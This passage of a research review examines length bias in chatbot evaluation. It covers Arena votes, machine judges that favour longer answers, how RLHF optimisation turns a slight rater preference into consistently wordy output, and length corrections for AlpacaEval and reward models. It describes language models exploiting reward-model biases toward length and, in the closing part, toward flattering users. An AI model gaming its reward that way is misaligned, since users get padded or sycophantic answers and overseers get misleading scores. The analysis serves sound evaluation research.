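In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) compared the overall Arena ranking with separate rankings for 115 visitors who had each voted at least 25 times. With Bradley–Terry scores, the correlation between a visitor's ranking and the overall one averaged 0.04, and it was below 0.1 for 57% of the visitors. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings put the models in the same order, and random orders average 0. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide to most people's preferences.

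Much of this difference could be chance. The data cover 20 models and each vote involves two, so a visitor with 25 votes saw each model two or three times on average. Even someone whose tastes matched the average perfectly would produce an unreliable ranking from so few comparisons. The average visitor asked 59 different questions and so saw each model only about six times.

The scoring method also made a large difference. With Elo ratings, the average correlation was 0.43. Elo starts every model at the same rating and moves it by at most 32 points per vote, so one or two votes cannot change it much. Bradley–Terry can give an extreme score to a model that happened to win or lose all of its few comparisons, which would lower the correlation even among people with ordinary tastes.

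Splitting each visitor's votes in half and making a ranking from each half would help to separate taste from chance. If the two rankings matched each other but not the overall ranking, the visitor would have distinctive preferences. If they differed from each other, there would be too little information to tell whether the visitor did. Gârbacea and colleagues tested whether the average correlations could be zero, which does not separate taste from chance.

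The study also looked at preferences between models, not at preferences for long or short answers. Caoui addresses length more directly, finding that tastes differ mainly over style, including readability, verbosity, tone and formatting. Some of this variation comes from the question and not the person. To use Caoui's examples, the same person could want no extra words when asking for "a concise Python script" but an organised answer when asking for a detailed plan for a trip to Paris.

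Real differences in taste would help explain why raters in the rewriting experiment agreed so little about length. They would also limit how well any single adjustment for length can work, because a correction that suits the average voter would be too strong for some and too weak for others.

### What developers do with votes and complaints

Developers who know what wins votes can train a model to provide it. The model Meta entered in Chatbot Arena in 2025, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, differed from the Llama 4 Maverick it had released to the public. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 head-to-head results, added the public version to the site, and changed its policies to prevent a repeat.

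In LMArena's example ranking of the released votes, without style control, the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick came ninth, just ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Chen and colleagues name it among the models with strong stylistic and emotional appeal, and it ranked lower when they controlled for style and tone. Showdown did not use the experimental version, and Llama 4 Maverick came last of 13 models there before any adjustment. The two sites had different users and different models, so comparing their rankings does not measure how much Meta gained from the customisation. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from length, because training on preferences can change the length, formatting and tone of a model's answers together.

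Complaints that chatbots are too wordy, still common in 2026, are weak evidence against the voting results. People who are happy with long answers have little reason to say so in public, and those who complain usually haven't compared the answer with a shorter one. According to Caoui, OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after releasing GPT-5 because many users preferred the older model's style, and it lets people adjust how warm and enthusiastic GPT-5 sounds and how many emoji it uses. These changes, made in 2025, concern tone more than length. They show that OpenAI took complaints about style seriously, but not that most users wanted shorter answers.

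## Comparison: how reward models and machine judges differ from people

A chatbot can become wordy because raters like long answers, or because the reward models and machine judges that imitate raters favour length more than raters do. To separate these causes, researchers need people and machines to judge the same pairs of answers.

### Pairs in which people chose the shorter answer

Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of this kind in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*. They first had a small model, Vicuna, write 100 answers to each of three creative tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Hawaii. GPT-4 then compared pairs of answers to the same task, in both orders. It tended to choose the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. This alone does not show bias, because the longer answers may have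 been better.

In HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences from Anthropic, people also leaned towards longer answers. GPT-4 usually agreed with them when they had chosen the longer answer, but agreement was low when they had chosen the shorter one, because GPT-4 still tended to choose the longer.

Saito and colleagues measured this as the difference between two error rates, counting any disagreement with the human choice as an error:

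verbosity bias = P(error | people chose the shorter answer) − P(error | people chose the longer answer)

The result was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for the older GPT-3.5. A judge that made errors equally often in both cases would score 0.

A judge can get a positive score without choosing longer answers more often than people do. Suppose people choose the longer answer in 60% of pairs, and a judge ignores the content and picks the longer answer in a random 60%. It will disagree with people on 60% of the pairs where they chose the shorter answer and on 40% of the others, which gives a score of 0.2. Random errors could therefore account for part of GPT-4's score, but probably not all of it. If people chose the longer answer 60% of the time, GPT-4 could have had the same rate and still got its score only by disagreeing with them on about two-thirds of the pairs where they chose the longer answer.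 Its agreement on those pairs was high.

An earlier test by Zheng and colleagues, which Saito and colleagues describe, comes closer to isolating the effect of padding. Judges compared a list with a version that repeated its items. The repetition fooled GPT-3.5 and the first version of Claude more than 90% of the time, but GPT-4 less than 10%. GPT-4 could evidently detect crude padding and still tend to favour longer answers when the answers were more natural.

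*BiasReducer* (2026) builds a test for reward models from the cases that are difficult for machines. The test consists of Arena votes in which people rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as its rival and had at least as much formatting. A model that favors longer answers will do badly on it, but a model that always chose the shorter answer would score perfectly. The test is therefore informative only alongside another in which people sometimes chose the longer answer.

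### A newer comparison in seven languages

In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) compared people with twelve machine judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fifteen experienced annotators judged 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. For each pair, they chose a winner or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and explained every choice in writing. They spent an average of 12 minutes on each pair.

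On average, people preferred the longer answer 60.2% of the time, even though they had time to read and check facts, and the judges preferred it 64.9% of the time. The human figures seem to count a tie as half a preference for each answer. In the table, the figure for each criterion is an average over languages, and the figure for each language is an average over criteria.

| Criterion or language | People preferred longer (%) | Judges preferred longer (%) | Difference (points) |
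|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 65.4 | 66.8 | +1.4 |
| Naturalness | 59.4 | 65.9 | +6.5 |
| Truthfulness | 57.2 | 63.4 | +6.2 |
| Safety | 51.0 | 57.2 | +6.2 |
| Overall quality | 67.8 | 71.0 | +3.2 |
| English | 53.9 | 61.4 | +7.5 |
| French | 60.5 | 63.6 | +3.1 |
| Hindi | 77.0 | 74.2 | −2.8 |
| Norwegian | 52.7 | 61.6 | +8.9 |
| Spanish | 53.6 | 62.5 | +8.9 |
| Urdu | 63.9 | 72.1 | +8.1 |
| Yoruba | 59.5 | 58.8 | −0.7 |

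Ties explain some of the gap. People called 94.6% of pairs a tie on safety and 72.4% on truthfulness, while the judges did so much less often. When people called a tie and a judge did not, the judge chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time. This matters for padding, because extra words that add no facts should leave two answers tied on truthfulness.

The gap also depended on how much longer one answer was. When comparing overall quality, judges and people chose the longer answer about equally often if the lengths differed by less than 25%. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, the judges chose it 9.1 points more often than people did.

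The gap between machine judges and people varied widely by model. GPT-4o mini chose the longer answer 11.3 points more often than people did, GPT-5 3.7 points more often and Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.8. In English, however, GPT-5 chose it 4.4 points less often. Two small models also chose it slightly less often than people on average, but they often failed to give a usable verdict. Without the three least reliable judges, the average gap rises from 4.7 points to 6.5, and the negative gaps in Hindi and Yoruba disappear.

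Combining several machine judges may not help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. The five best judges agreed with each other more than with people (0.46 against 0.28 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). Their majority vote agreed with people slightly less than the best single judge did.

Only one person labelled each pair, so Mikhailov and colleagues could not measure how often two people would have disagreed. They also warn that longer answers differed in content as well as length. This probably explains why the gap they found is much smaller than the one between reward models and raters in the controlled rewrites. A judge that favours length will agree with people when the longer answer contains something they want.

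Machine judges also reward length in medical answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the judges' ranking on one set of questions and 3.00 places in six-turn conversations. These estimates compare answers to the same question ranked by the same judge, and control for which model wrote each answer. They don't show whether doctors would have ranked the answers differently.

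### How a weak preference grows in training

The human preference for longer answers can be very slight. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, preferred answers averaged about 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. Two steps in training can turn a slight preference like this into a strong one.

Fitting a reward model can turn raters' slight preference for longer answers into a consistent one. Correctness can be hard to learn from examples, but every answer has a length that the model can use. If raters choose the longer answer in 56% of pairs, a reward model that learned only to prefer length would predict 56% of their choices. When two answers were otherwise equal, raters would still choose the shorter one 44% of the time, but the model would always score the longer one higher.

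The second step is optimisation. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used λ to set the size of the penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point. In theory, the best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/λ), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose the starting model gives a short answer to a question 90% of the time and an equally good long one 10% of the time. Raters choose the long answer in 56% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it about 0.24 higher (ln(56/44)). The table shows the result for two values of λ that Singhal and colleagues used, 0.12 (a strict penalty) and 0.04 (their standard penalty).

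| Training | Odds of the long answer multiply by | Share of long answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10% |
| λ = 0.12 | e² ≈ 7.4 | 45% |
| λ = 0.04 | e⁶ ≈ 403 | 98% |

In this example, raters chose the long answer only slightly more often than the short one, but the trained model almost always writes the long one. The percentages are only illustrative, because real training usually stops before it reaches this solution and reward models use different scales. This effect can occur without any error in the reward model, which here reproduces the raters' 56% exactly.

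A reward model's errors can strengthen the preference for longer answers. Hosking and colleagues found that people's scores rose with length only until repetition became a problem. A reward model that has seen few extremely long answers may not have learned where the benefit stops, and training can push the language model to write answers of that length.

### How much of the gain from RLHF was length

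Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the improvement in reward came from longer answers. They grouped answers from before and after RLHF into 20-token length bands and compared scores within each band, so that a large change in length could not explain a gain. They used three kinds of preference data and models based on Llama 7B.

| Data | Where the preferences came from | Average length before and after (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length |
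|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, general questions | People's choices | 100 → 230 | 2.0% |
| Stack, technical questions | Upvotes on a website | 203 → 257 | 53.4% |
| RLCD, conversations | Automatic, from prompts for better and worse answers | 59 → 94 | 27.2% |

The 2.0% figure is uncertain because few WebGPT answers from before and after training were similar in length. With the strict penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15.1%. By both figures, most of the gain on WebGPT came from longer answers. The Stack answers were already near the maximum length before training, so there was less to gain from lengthening them.

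Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by how close they were to a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. Machine judges preferred the resulting model to the starting one 56% of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. The figures were 64% and 63% on RLCD, and 59% and 58% on Stack.

The machine judges may have favored longer answers. To check, Singhal and colleagues had the starting model write eight answers to each question and kept the longest. On WebGPT, these won only 48% of the time, although they were longer than the answers from the model trained on length alone (141 tokens against 118). So training on length had improved something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive text, so the model had to write more descriptively to reach the target. On Stack, the longest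 of eight answers won 57% of the time, so the judges' preference for length could explain most of the result there.

The reward models seem to have learned little about people's choices besides length. On WebGPT, the ordinary reward model correctly predicted 61.5% of the choices, and its scores correlated with length at 0.72. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the training data so that longer answers no longer won more often, the correlation fell to −0.13 and accuracy to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

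Training can also make answers wordier when the data contains no human preference for long ones. No rater chose between the RLCD answers, yet training on them made the model's answers 59% longer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a similar result for training with rubrics, which are checklists that a machine applies to each answer. Items that required something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer answers satisfied more of them. Items that required something to be absent showed no such link with length. Such a rubric could give the padded answer about bread a point for naming a mechanism and take nothing off for repeating it.

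Current reward models do not all favour length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested them on school mathematics questions, where both short and long solutions can be correct. An older model rewarded verbosity, but state-of-the-art ones could overcorrect and penalise it. The 2023 results are therefore more useful for explaining how a language model can become wordy than for describing the reward models developers use now.

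### Correcting scores to equal length

AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's own answers. It did not originally adjust for length, because people had shown biases similar to the judge's in the data its creators analysed. Once it became a public leaderboard, developers had a reason to exploit those biases. Asking GPT-4 Turbo for as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 64.3%, and asking it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

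Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts, much as style control does for Arena's votes:

P(model wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(m + φ × tanh(d / s) + q))

Here m is the difference in quality between the two models, d is the difference in length between their answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and q allows for the difficulty of the instruction. The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length has less effect. Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and leave the other terms unchanged to get the corrected win rate.

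For example, suppose m and q are both 0, φ is 1, and an answer is one standard deviation longer than its rival. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the longer answer has a 68% chance of winning before the correction and 50% after it.

The correction shrank GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The comparison dates from early 2024, before LMSYS introduced style control, so the Arena ranking still included voters' own preference for length. Removing the judge's length preference entirely still brought the rankings closer, which suggests that the judge's preference was considerably stronger than the voters'. However, the improvement could be due to chance (p = .07).

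The regression also can't reliably show whether an answer lost because it was short. Dubois and colleagues cut most of a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters, but left intact those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. A simple version of the correction treated the losses as an effect of length and raised the model's score from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of the length term reduced this to 12.2%.

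The method assumes that developers want to know which answer would win if both were the same length. That question is sensible when two models give the same information in different numbers of words, but less useful when the shorter answer leaves out something the reader needs.

### Information people want

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length matters mostly through the information it carries. They divide the quality behind a win rate into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of abuse, and is supposed to be independent of length. Information mass is the amount of information in an answer. They estimate it with a form of entropy, and it normally grows with length.

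In one test, GPT-4 both wrote and judged the answers. An answer repeated three times, which added length but no information, lost to the original more often than it won. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. Answers written when GPT-4 was asked for comprehensive coverage won, while those written when it was asked for only the most crucial points lost.

The judge's preference for longer answers also had a limit. Answers averaging 146 words won 20.7% of comparisons with GPT-4's ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words. The win rate rose to 71.2% at an average of 708 words, then fell to 67.0% at 913.

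The two parts are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Hu and colleagues treat wordiness as a loss of desirability and report that very long answers become less consistent, so desirability does depend on length. Entropy also doesn't measure whether the reader wanted the information. For example, the chemistry in the padded answer about bread adds information for every reader, but only some of them would want it.

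Their strongest evidence comes from 25 technology professionals and researchers with expertise in language models, who compared GPT-4's ordinary answers with answers it wrote under three instructions. The table gives the win rates of the instructed answers.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | People | Machine judge | Machine judge after length control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
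| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The judge's uncorrected win rates were within about 5 percentage points of the human ones each time, while its length-controlled win rates were off by as much as 24. People liked the concise answers even less than the judge did. The pattern was the same for concise answers from Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5, which had human win rates of 5.7% and 9.2% but length-controlled win rates of 25.7% and 31.0%. Removing all the effect of length therefore removed a preference that these people had.

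This does not contradict the results of the controlled rewrites, because those were meant to keep an answer's content, while an instruction to give only the most crucial points removes some of that content. Experts on language models may also want more detail than the general public.

This also doesn't contradict the improved correlation with Arena, because the same correction can improve a leaderboard and still predict individual choices badly. Dubois and colleagues compared rankings of different models, some of which may have ranked higher because of length that voters did not value. In Hu and colleagues' comparisons, the answers came from the same model and differed mainly in how much they covered.

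Hu and colleagues propose comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length, using 200-word bands. With this method, the judge and the human participants differed by only about one point. However, the participants were also comparing answers of similar length, and the win rate they gave GPT-4's concise answers rose from 10.8% to 29.6%. The method measures how good an answer is for its length, but not whether that length suits the question.

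### Letting the question set the length

Developers who correct a reward model must also decide how much of people's preference for length to treat as an error. *ODIN* (Chen, 2024) trains a reward model to give each answer two scores, one that correlates with length and one that does not, and discards the length score before training the language model. This method treats the entire preference for length as an error.

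Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, keep both scores and let the question determine how much length counts:

reward = quality score + w(question) × length score

The reward model learns w, the weight on the length score, from the wording of the question. Bu and colleagues expect people to want a long answer to "Explain to me like I'm five" and a direct one to a question about why garlic is spicy. An answer that scores 1 point higher on length and 0.3 points lower on quality than another wins when w is 0.5 and loses when w is 0.1.

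They tested this on WebGPT's human choices with a model based on Vicuna 7B. They split the pairs into "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" groups by comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers. The length-sensitive pairs seem to be those in which people chose the longer answer. The last column gives the average length of a language model's answers after training on each reward model. The average before training was 198 tokens.

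| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors on length-neutral pairs | Errors on length-sensitive pairs | Answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 64.2% | 19.5% | 261 |
| Trained on length-balanced data | 59.1% | 37.2% | 44.3% | 125 |
| Length score discarded | 57.9% | 39.1% | 45.1% | 206 |
| Length depends on the question | 63.2% | 46.6% | 30.5% | 228 |

The ordinary reward model was wrong on nearly two-thirds of the length-neutral pairs, which is worse than guessing. Both uniform corrections reduced those errors but more than doubled the errors on length-sensitive pairs, and overall accuracy fell. Letting the effect of length depend on the question gave the best overall accuracy, by a small margin.

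The answer lengths give a rough estimate of how much of the added wordiness came from raters' preferences. Training on the ordinary reward model added 63 tokens to the average answer, and training on the question-dependent one added 30. If the question-dependent model had captured people's preferences exactly, about half of the 63-token increase would reflect those preferences, and the rest would come from the ordinary model exaggerating them. But it was far from exact, and these figures come from one dataset and one small model, so the true split could be very different.

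With GPT-4o as the judge, answers from question-dependent training beat those from ordinary training in 37% of comparisons, lost in 28% and tied in the rest. The answers from question-dependent training were shorter on average, so a bias toward longer answers does not explain their lead. Such a bias could explain some of the losses of the model trained on balanced data, which won 25% of its comparisons and lost 45%, with answers less than half as long as those it was compared with.

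Bu and colleagues assume that everyone who asks the same question wants roughly the same length, but Caoui's analysis of Arena votes suggests that tastes in verbosity vary. A correction based on the question can produce a concise answer to a simple query, but it cannot adjust for whether the reader is curious or hurried unless the wording shows which they are.

Correcting a reward model's bias toward length can also increase the effect of its other biases. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that reward models rely on several features only loosely related to quality, including agreement with the user's beliefs. If developers stop a reward model from rewarding length, training can reinforce the remaining features more strongly. The language model's answers may then become shorter and more flattering.
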